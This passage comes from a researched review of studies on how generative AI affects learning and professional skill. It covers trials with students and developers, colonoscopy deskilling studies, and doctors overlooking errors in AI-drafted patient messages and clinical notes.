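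The second trial instead screened people with a short unaided pretest, and the gap shrank, with AI users answering 71% of the questions correctly and the others 77%. The AI users skipped 10% of the questions and the others 7%, a difference small enough to be chance. The third trial used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI users answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

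Liu and colleagues' results probably don't show that people failed to form a standard. Most participants could already do simple fractions, and fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have undone that. The researchers suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. The comparison group also got more useful practice. Participants saw the correct solution after submitting a wrong answer, and people who copied correct answers from the AI would rarely have received that correction.

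In the second trial, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. This fits the pattern among the developers. But the 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the comparison group's 77%, even though both groups had worked through the same problems without help. Those who ignored the AI were presumably more able or more determined to begin with, and the pretest of three easy problems was too crude to detect this. Differences of this size between people who choose to use AI in different ways are therefore weak evidence of how the AI affected them.

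Bastani, Bastani and colleagues used random assignment to avoid that problem in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. About 1,000 high-school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that offered hints designed by teachers, or without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints removed nearly all of the harm, but students who used it did no better than those who had practised without AI.

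PsyPost reports that most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer, that its answers were correct only 51% of the time, and that students copied the wrong ones too. The other chatbot, a tutor built around teachers' hints, presumably misled students less often, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from copying answers and how much from the answers being wrong.

Longer use of AI may do more harm to learning. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (2026), David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu studied secondary-school students in a single county in central China, according to PPC Land. The Decoder reports that the study covered 26,000 students and that the harm to learning took two full years to appear. Students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for at least five hours lost 30%. The strongest third of students lost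 more than the weakest third. These comparisons by hours of use have the same weakness as those between types of user, because students who were already losing interest in schoolwork may have turned to AI more.

### Trials in which the AI users did better

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz ran a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students at the University of Minnesota. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, the students had four tasks: writing a memo that drew the law together from a package of materials, answering multiple-choice questions, applying the law to a client's problem, and revising a memo.

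Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to synthesize the law did 50% to 70% better than the others and finished sooner. All the students then completed a legal analysis without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better, though Minnesota Law doesn't report by how much. *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz, reports that this result surprised the researchers.

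Schwarcz thinks the result came from the AI giving students a firmer grasp of the legal framework and the authorities, which they then applied to the client's problem. That supports a narrower claim than the one he made to Law360, that using AI well can "make you a better lawyer". A junior who got a clear summary of the law on withholding rent would also write a better memo for the bakery that afternoon. That wouldn't show she would do better on next month's case about a boundary wall, and an internal standard has to work on both.

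The largest experiments with results that favour AI concern cover letters. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) first gave everyone a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as making the text easy to read. In one experiment with 2,238 people, some then practised by rewriting a letter with an AI tool that applied the principles, others practised alone, and a third group did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI, with copying and pasting disabled.

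The people who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much during practice as the people who practised alone, but then wrote letters that scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. A day later, the gap was 0.41. The people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised at all, which counts against the idea that producing work is what teaches. In the previous section's terms, they did plenty of making but got very little correction.

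In another experiment by Lira and colleagues, with 2,003 people, one group looked at a single letter that the AI had rewritten but could not edit it. This group spent the least time, yet on the unaided test they did as well as the people who had practised with the tool and 0.37 standard deviations better than those who had practised alone. The researchers conclude that people learned from the AI's example.

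The scoring probably favoured the AI group, because GPT-4o marked the letters on the same five principles the tool was built to apply. Participants who used the tool had in effect seen a model answer. The AI group had a smaller advantage with human readers, who picked its letters 54% of the time and the solo group's letters 50% of the time when choosing which of two applicants they would rather interview. In a third experiment, Lira and colleagues compared the tool with personal feedback from professional editors who had 25 years' experience on average. The AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the five principles, but human readers were equally willing to interview both groups.

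In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. One group could use AI, and about two-thirds of its members did. On a multiple-choice test straight afterwards, taken without AI, the comparison group averaged 56.3% and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. On a new test a week later, the comparison group averaged 49.5% and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher. Both gaps are about 0.27 standard deviations.

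Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for about a third of the AI group's gain on the immediate test. Students in that group were 12.6 points more likely to break the rules during the test.

At the second session, the students also wrote another essay, all without AI. Graders gave the AI group higher marks for style and clarity and for relevance to the question. The AI group also scored higher for accuracy, evidence, organisation and overall quality, but those differences could be due to chance. The AI group wrote at least as well as the other students even though, in the first session a week earlier, it had spent less of its time writing and more of it reading and searching.

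Contractor and Reyes then used chat logs to separate students who had the AI explain things from students who had it do the work. The second group's first essays were much better than those of students without AI, by 0.54 standard deviations. A week later the advantage had shrunk to 0.02, which is effectively nothing. These students had gained no lasting skill from handing over the essay, but they had not fallen behind either. (There were perhaps two dozen of them, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.)

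Other trials found little effect. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?* (Franco, Irmert and Isaksson, 2026), 572 people studied an unfamiliar topic by browsing the web, with AI, or with guided AI. The study found no overall effect of AI access on an exam taken without it. Shen and Tamkin describe earlier work in which AI helped people write emails and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared once they worked alone. They also cite a study in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for consultants with no technical background, who could do data science with AI but could no longer do it once the AI was taken away.

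Evidence from ordinary jobs is scarcer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents resolved about 15% more issues with an AI assistant. Contractor and Reyes cite this study as evidence that AI also helped the agents learn. Support agents face many similar questions and often find out quickly whether an answer worked, so they may learn more easily from an AI's suggestions than a lawyer who handles a few disputes a year.

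Contractor and Reyes also compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That average is a poor guide to the effects of delegated drafting, because many of the gains came from AI that coached learners or from teacher-guided sessions. Losses came more often from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

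### Why the results disagree

Many of these researchers attribute the split to whether people engage with the AI or hand the work over to it. Some evidence supports this. The developers who asked for explanations did well, as did the students who used AI as a tutor. Contractor and Reyes note that in the Chinese study, the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had outsourced it. However, most of this evidence compares people who chose for themselves how to use AI. Bastani and colleagues' experiment did assign students to different chatbots, but the chatbots also differed in the quality of their help.

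The example-only group in Lira and colleagues' study is harder to explain this way. These people wrote nothing and asked nothing, yet they learned as much as those who practised with the tool. They may have engaged by reading closely, just after a lesson that told them what to look for. If so, learning depends on comparing the draft with some idea of quality, which people can do without writing anything.

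What people learn from a draft also depends on how much of the standard they can see in the finished work. A good cover letter shows its principles, so anyone can notice the short paragraphs and copy them. But nobody could work out how to find a common denominator just from seeing that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2. Lira and colleagues make a similar point when they doubt that their result would extend to maths or programming. A draft can therefore be accurate without being a good model. In Liu and colleagues' trials, the AI had the correct solutions, and people who used it still did worse afterwards.

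A junior lawyer can learn more from a finished legal memo than a student can from the answer to a fractions problem, but less than an applicant can from a finished cover letter. If an AI draft for the bakery opens with clause 9, the junior can see that the clause matters in this dispute, but not what would prompt a lawyer to look for such a clause. If the draft overlooks clause 9, she is learning from a flawed example and has no way of knowing it.

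The trials also differ in what people without AI were doing, which may explain more of the difference in results than the AI users' behavior does. People working alone learned most when they got feedback on their mistakes. A program that contains a mistake often fails to run, and Liu and colleagues showed the right solution after every wrong answer. In those trials, AI users missed much of that feedback. But the people who rewrote cover letters alone got one suggestion for improvement, and the undergraduates seem to have had nobody to point out the problems in their first essay. For these two groups, AI replaced practice that taught little, so people lost less learning by using it and could gain a good example.

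None of the trials tested this explanation directly, and at least one result doesn't fit it well. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2023 study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations on a test of modifying code, taken a week after people had learned with AI. The people without AI in that study would also have seen their mistakes when they ran their code. The researchers may have used AI in a way that left learners more to do, or the time pressure in Shen and Tamkin's study may have led developers to hand over more work than they otherwise would.

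If the explanation is broadly right, firms that cite the favourable trials have a weaker case, because evidence that AI beats practising alone does not show that it can replace a senior lawyer's mark-up. The closest evidence on that question comes from Lira and colleagues, who compared AI with professional editors. AI did about as well, but the editors were correcting style in a one-page letter.

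Trials have found both harm and gains, whether they tested people soon after practice or later. Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes and found harm, as did Liu and colleagues, while Lira and colleagues found gains both immediately and a day later. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates did worse for some time after AI-assisted coursework, whereas Contractor and Reyes found that most of the gain in their trial lasted a week. The short training is a bigger limitation. Most of these trials gave people less than an hour with the AI, and even chick-sexers need several weeks of corrected practice to become competent. People can learn some facts about CRISPR or how to lay out a letter in an hour, but that is hardly long enough to show whether they will develop professional standards.

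### Producing work and finding faults

A newcomer could also learn to produce better work without learning to find faults in someone else's, or the reverse. The unaided tests mostly measured production and knowledge.

| Trial | What people did without AI | Result for people who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered questions on concepts, reading code and diagnosing errors | Worse, especially at diagnosing errors |
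| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions or answered reading questions | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | Sat a maths exam | Worse with the ordinary chatbot, about equal with the tutor |
| Minnesota Law | Applied the law to a client's problem | Better |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewrote a cover letter | Better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Answered factual and conceptual questions and wrote an essay | Better on the questions, partly better on the essay |
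| Franco and colleagues | Sat an exam on a new topic | No overall difference |

Only Shen and Tamkin's quiz had a section on finding errors, and that section gave the worst result for AI users. We can't calculate d′ from it, because the researchers report scores on debugging questions rather than hit and false-alarm rates. Developers who had used AI could follow what a piece of code did nearly as well as the others, but they were worse at working out why it failed. A reviewer with the same weakness would understand every line of an AI draft but might approve it without noticing its errors.

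People rewriting a cover letter have to notice what is clumsy before they can improve it. But Lira and colleagues' participants knew that their job was to improve the letter, so they never had to decide whether it needed improving. The faults were also stylistic. A letter can follow all five principles and still claim a qualification that the applicant doesn't have, just as the reply about ibuprofen can be clear and polite but dangerous.

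In the last stage of the Minnesota trial, which was closer to a reviewer's job, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weaker memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Some able students had just written the better version themselves, but apparently failed to recognise that the AI's version was worse and reject it.

Part of that decline may be regression to the mean. A student whose first draft scores very well has usually had some luck with the question or the marker, so her next score will tend to be lower whatever she does. Everyone in the trial used AI to revise, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the drop to expect from luck alone.

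## How an established skill fades when it goes unused

The people in those trials were learning something new. A lawyer who has written memos for twenty years already has an internal standard, and she could lose some of it when AI takes over her drafting. Long before software could write a memo, psychologists were measuring what happens to unused skills, and their results suggest that how much of her standard she keeps depends on which part of the work she stops doing.

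### What people forgot before AI

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Winfred Arthur and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies in which people learned a task, stopped doing it and later tried it again. The longer the break, the more skill they had lost. After more than a year, average performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, below roughly nine in ten of the original scores. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

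Judging a legal memo is a cognitive task that demands accuracy, so these findings are a concern for reviewers. But the people studied had usually learned the task recently, and a skill fades more slowly when someone has practised it well beyond competence, as most senior professionals have.

The lawyer also still works with memos, and may read more of them than ever. Airline pilots are in a similar position, because they sit in the cockpit while the autopilot does most of the flying. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their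 position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

If the same holds for lawyers, one who stops drafting will still be able to write a clear paragraph. She is more likely to lose the habit of asking what a memo needs to cover before she sees one. She might improve the wording of an AI draft for the bakery with the leaking roof but not notice that nobody has asked whether the bakery reported the leak in writing.

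In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had long used software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm withdrew the software, the accountants found they could no longer do work that had once been routine. The researchers describe a loop in which people who rely on a system pay less attention to what it does, become less able to check it, and so rely on it more. The study covered only one firm, so it shows that such a loss can happen but not how often. The accountants had also handed over the task completely, whereas someone reviewing an AI draft at least reads it.

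Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But they also cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. These results may differ because a student with a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a driver following directions decides very little. If so, people lose skill at the part of a task that the tool takes over. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might do more damage than earlier tools because it takes over composition as well as storage and calculation, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

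### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence on AI and established skill comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel, looking for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. AI systems watch the video and mark suspected polyps on the screen. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancer.

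Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months or so before the system's introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

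| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Median age | 62 | 59 |
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Patients under sedation | 77.1% | 81.9% |

At their earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. Detection fell at all four centres. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be quite small.

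The main weakness is that the two groups contained different patients. A detection rate depends both on how many patients have adenomas, which nobody knows for either group, and on how many of those cases the doctors catch. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had adenomas, which would mean the doctors caught 71% of those cases. If 40% of the later patients also had adenomas, the catch rate fell to 56%, which would be a serious loss. But if only 31.5% of the later patients had them, the doctors were still catching 71% and had lost nothing.

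The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the result barely changed. They could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and there is good reason to suspect some. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. People who would otherwise have waited longer may have been less likely to have adenomas.

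The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends drawing the camera back out and inspecting the bowel. A doctor who hurries will miss more. Total workload may not have risen, since the diagnostic patients filled slots left by screening, but without withdrawal times the researchers can't rule out that the doctors worked faster in the second period.

Detection rates can drift even without AI, so a group of similar centres that did not use it would have helped to show whether detection was falling elsewhere. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, reported in AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, detection fell slightly at the sites that did not use AI.

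Margondai and colleagues, summarising published criticism of the Polish study, add that the secondary outcomes did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, much the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate for advanced adenomas was flat, but the doctors found only about 50 of them before and 40 after, too few to reveal a moderate change. Advanced adenomas also tend to be larger and easier to see. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which AI mostly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 millimetres. If doctors had come to rely on AI for those, they would miss small adenomas without it but still find the large ones.

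Another objection is that the fall could be regression to the mean, which Budzyń and colleagues accept is possible. The two centres with the highest initial rates dropped the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. Regression to the mean would explain that, but it doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres.

### Lost skill or changed habit

Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They did 648 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI, so they were still practising unaided nearly half the time. Each did only about 40 of the study's AI-assisted procedures on average. It would be odd if a skill built over 27 years faded in three months under those conditions. It seems more likely that the doctors searched less attentively, which is closer to Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation. They suppose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and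 less focused when they have to decide without it.

Some experiments support this. Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less while watching colonoscopies with AI. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's markings instead of searching systematically. Budzyń and colleagues cite a similar study of breast screening, in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

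A lost ability and a changed habit need different remedies. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover within days if told about it, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma would need retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers could withdraw the AI for several weeks and see how quickly detection recovers. They could also ask the doctors to pick out adenomas in still images, which would test recognition without much searching.

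Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, proposed a third interpretation, skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable argument about how work could change, but they also claim that the study shows reallocation already happening. The study didn't measure how well doctors did those other tasks, so it can't show that doctors got better at them.

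In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as hypothesis-generating and said the field needs good clinical studies to test whether the effect is real. They also cited a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. The aviation evidence is mixed too, because Casner's pilots had largely kept their manual flying skills.

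A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. They compared 4,712 colonoscopies, matching patients with similar characteristics. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving in the procedures they did without AI. Those who started with lower rates showed no significant change.

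If AI eroded the skill through disuse, three years of use should do more damage than three months. Okumura's result therefore counts against that explanation, though not decisively. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning over three years could have hidden a small loss. Doctors whose initial rates were low partly through bad luck should have improved a little anyway, which could also have hidden a loss among them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the result comes from one centre, but still calls the study the first robust evidence that AI does not deskill doctors. The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but Budzyń and colleagues report no such pattern, and all the doctors they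 studied were highly experienced.

Sánchez grades clinical claims by the strength of their evidence, and a claim that rests on a single before-and-after study counts as a signal, one step below a demonstrated effect. That grade fits the Polish result, particularly since Okumura's team found nothing similar.

### From polyps to drafts

A doctor looking for polyps resembles a reviewer in some ways. She finds no adenoma in most patients, so she has to stay alert through long stretches when nothing is wrong. If she misses one, she usually doesn't find out. But the AI in these studies helped her judge, by marking possible polyps, rather than producing work for her to judge. The closest equivalent in a law firm is software that highlights doubtful passages in a memo, and the Polish study is a warning about what might happen when a firm switches such software off.

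An adenoma also looks much the same from one year to the next, and a laboratory can confirm what it is, but neither is true of a weak legal argument. The two colonoscopy studies don't show whether people lose their sense of what a good argument looks like. They are more informative about whether people keep searching once they are used to having help.

A study of cancer treatment comes closer to the case of professionals reviewing AI drafts. Before radiation therapy, specialists called dosimetrists design a plan that aims enough radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy organs. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study at a North American hospital system where AI had begun to draft these plans for clinicians to review and adjust. The researchers worked with 42 people (15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists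 and 8 administrators) through 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched participants think aloud as they worked.

Planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but some staff began to check less. One dosimetrist, who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. An oncologist with 16 years' experience said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was off in a complex plan, but this now happened less often.

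By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and had no earlier timings for comparison, so the evidence for a decline is mostly self-reported. Experiences also varied. An oncologist with 20 years' experience reported ignoring the AI's plan altogether when a patient's anatomy was unusual, while less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases.

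The staff talked with researchers over a year about how AI was affecting them, which may have encouraged them to see ordinary off days as signs of lost skill. Ehsan and colleagues also didn't test whether anyone had become worse at finding faults in a plan. A dosimetrist could be slower at making plans and still be just as good at rejecting bad ones. The oncologist whose alarm went off less often might have been reviewing plans with fewer faults.

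The study by Hümmer and colleagues of students and staff at a German academic institute has a similar gap. The researchers surveyed 21, 36 and then 23 people over about six months, and the share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. Participants worked on maths problems and, when they used ChatGPT, said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it. They remained confident that the solutions were right, but became less confident that they could prove the harder ones. The share who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%, so some were using AI for the checking as well.

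Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that these figures measure people's confidence in verifying rather than their ability to do it, and they suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong solutions to catch. Falling confidence could mean that people had become worse at checking, or that they had become more realistic, which would be an improvement given how overconfident reviewers tend to be. The group surveyed also changed between rounds, with students rising from 43% to 61%, so the later answers partly reflect different people.

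### A standard that drifts

A reviewer's judgement could change because of what she reads, as well as weaken from disuse. Professionals presumably keep adjusting their internal standard throughout their careers. A lawyer who used to read memos by twenty colleagues and now reads mostly AI drafts may come to treat the drafts' typical qualities as normal. Because she gets little correction, each draft she approves becomes another example to her of an acceptable memo, whether or not it was sound.

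One physicist with 21 years' experience told Ehsan and colleagues in an interview that he felt his intuition for a good plan was getting lazy. He said the AI's suggestions "all start to look 'right' to me", even when they weren't perfect. This is one person's impression, and he may have been checking less carefully rather than losing the skill.

Research shows that machine text can affect what people write and say. Antonio Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, found that translations made by correcting machine output were simpler and closer to the original language's patterns than translations written from scratch. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that words favoured by ChatGPT, such as "delve", became more common in recorded talks after its release. But a translator may leave a stiff sentence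 alone because fixing it would take time, even if she still dislikes it, and someone can pick up a word from AI without becoming more tolerant of bad arguments. Neither study tested whether professionals had changed their minds about what counts as sound work, so the idea that AI shifts their standards remains a hypothesis.

If a lawyer's standard has drifted towards the AI's, her sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) should fall for the faults that AI drafts typically contain and stay the same for others. Suppose AI memos about leases nearly always leave out whether the tenant gave written notice, but rarely misread a clause. A memo that omits the notice question will look complete to her, but she will still notice a misread clause. If she has only lost practice, she should become worse at finding both kinds of fault. Researchers could test this by giving experienced lawyers memos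 with both kinds and comparing those who have spent a year reading AI drafts with those who have not.

Drafting by hand might not help a lawyer whose standard for good work has drifted, because she would be writing to the new standard. She would need to read good work by people, or hear from someone who still notices what is missing. The drift could also be an improvement, for example if AI drafts are better organised than the average colleague's and she starts to expect clear organisation.

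### Why the loss is hard to notice

People may not notice their skill declining, because the work they produce with AI stays good. At the radiation clinics, plans were quicker and slightly better. One administrator called the numbers "exactly what success looks like", and another asked what the problem was if everything looked good. In the veterans' health system, according to AGA, detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted AI. Figures like these measure the doctor and the AI together, so they can improve while the doctor's unaided ability gets worse.

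AI can look more useful when doctors get worse at working without it. In the later months of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. A manager looking only at those months would conclude that AI had raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But before AI arrived, the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. If the patients were comparable, AI was making up for about half of a loss it had caused, but if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, there was no such loss. Without the earlier figures, nobody would have known to ask. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a loss could have exaggerated the benefits of AI in some randomised trials, because doctors in the comparison group had also been using it on other days.

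The reviewer has little evidence of whether her own skill has faded. When she misses a fault, the draft seems sound to her, even if she would have caught the fault two years ago. If she finds fewer faults than she used to, she can't tell whether the drafts have got better or she has got worse. The accountants discovered what they had forgotten only when the software was gone.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills. A physician can't learn from this whether she has lost any skills herself, or which ones. Endoscopists can at least look up their detection rates from before AI arrived. Few law firms have recorded how many faults their partners caught in a junior's memo, so most have no earlier figure for comparison.

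## Why competent reviewers still pass faulty drafts

A reviewer may know what a sound reply looks like and still approve a faulty one because she never checked the draft against what she knows. This seems to have happened to most of the doctors in an experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients. A missed fault therefore does not prove that a reviewer has lost her skill or never had it.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

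Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, recruited 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor dealt with 18 messages from fictitious patients. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

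- One reply misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug, when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty replies drafted by AI. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty replies unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% thought the drafts were safe to use and 70% thought they were accurate.

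Some doctors edited a faulty reply but left the fault in. Fifteen doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, and at most nine sent that reply unedited, so at least six had read enough of it to want to improve something else.

Primary-care doctors learn the signs of ketoacidosis in training, so it is unlikely that 15 out of 20 didn't know them. But all the doctors worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the signs when writing their own replies. We can't calculate d′ from the results either, because a doctor who edits a sound reply may only be making it friendlier rather than raising a false alarm.

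The simulation could be misleading in either direction. The doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work because the patients were fictitious, but at work they would also have had more interruptions and a full waiting room. With only 20 doctors, each one accounts for five percentage points, and four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a reply.

Doctors in real clinics are also choosier. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. Across the pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Professionals may therefore throw out many bad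 drafts before they start to edit, but this protects patients only from drafts that look bad. A faulty but plausible reply about a stomach bug would probably get through.

### What editing rates reveal

Hospitals can count the words doctors change in AI-drafted notes more easily than the faults they miss. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months. The software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing figures, the doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words. They left 143 of the notes (14.9%) unchanged.

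A sound note needs no editing, so these figures don't necessarily show rubber-stamping, although they look like it next to Biro's results. The doctors separately rated 356 draft notes and had no concerns about 68% of them. If they were right, they could have left far more notes unedited than they did. But the ratings came from the same doctors whose reviewing is in question, so they would not reflect any faults the doctors missed.

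The share of words changed is also a poor measure of what a reviewer has corrected. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, give the example of a draft that recorded a patient's dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as "one pump" twice a day, which the clinician changed to 500 mg. That edit barely registers in a word count, but it gives the next doctor a dose she can use. Conversely, the ear, nose and throat doctors in Taylor's study changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors, although they had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated. They were presumably adapting the notes to their specialty or their own taste. (There were only three of these doctors, and the editing figures cover just 21 of their notes.)

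Guo and colleagues examined the edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests or procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and only 7% style. When these clinicians edited a draft, they usually dealt with its substance. However, the sample included only edited notes, so we can't tell from it whether the unedited ones needed changes.

Doctors vary widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In Taylor's study, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed British general practitioners for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Of the 141 who used AI scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in editing over time as a sign of waning vigilance. That is sensible, but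 doctors would also edit less if the AI model improved. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to check independently how many faults remained in the notes its doctors had signed.

### Starting from someone else's answer

A draft gives the doctor an answer before she has formed one of her own. Checking it takes effort, and most of the time the answer is fine, so she gradually learns that the effort is wasted. Automation bias can develop this way even in a knowledgeable doctor. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors in their study became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. They also suggested that overworked doctors may welcome anything that might lighten their workload. Experience can change how readily people defer, but everyone who missed the errors was a practising physician.

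People who defer most may also be the most satisfied. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from an AI that gave biased advice. Those who accepted more of the bad advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). Most participants had noticed that it made mistakes. So it is not reassuring that 95% of the doctors in Biro's study found the drafts helpful, because accepting a reply at a glance saves a doctor time whether or not the reply is right.

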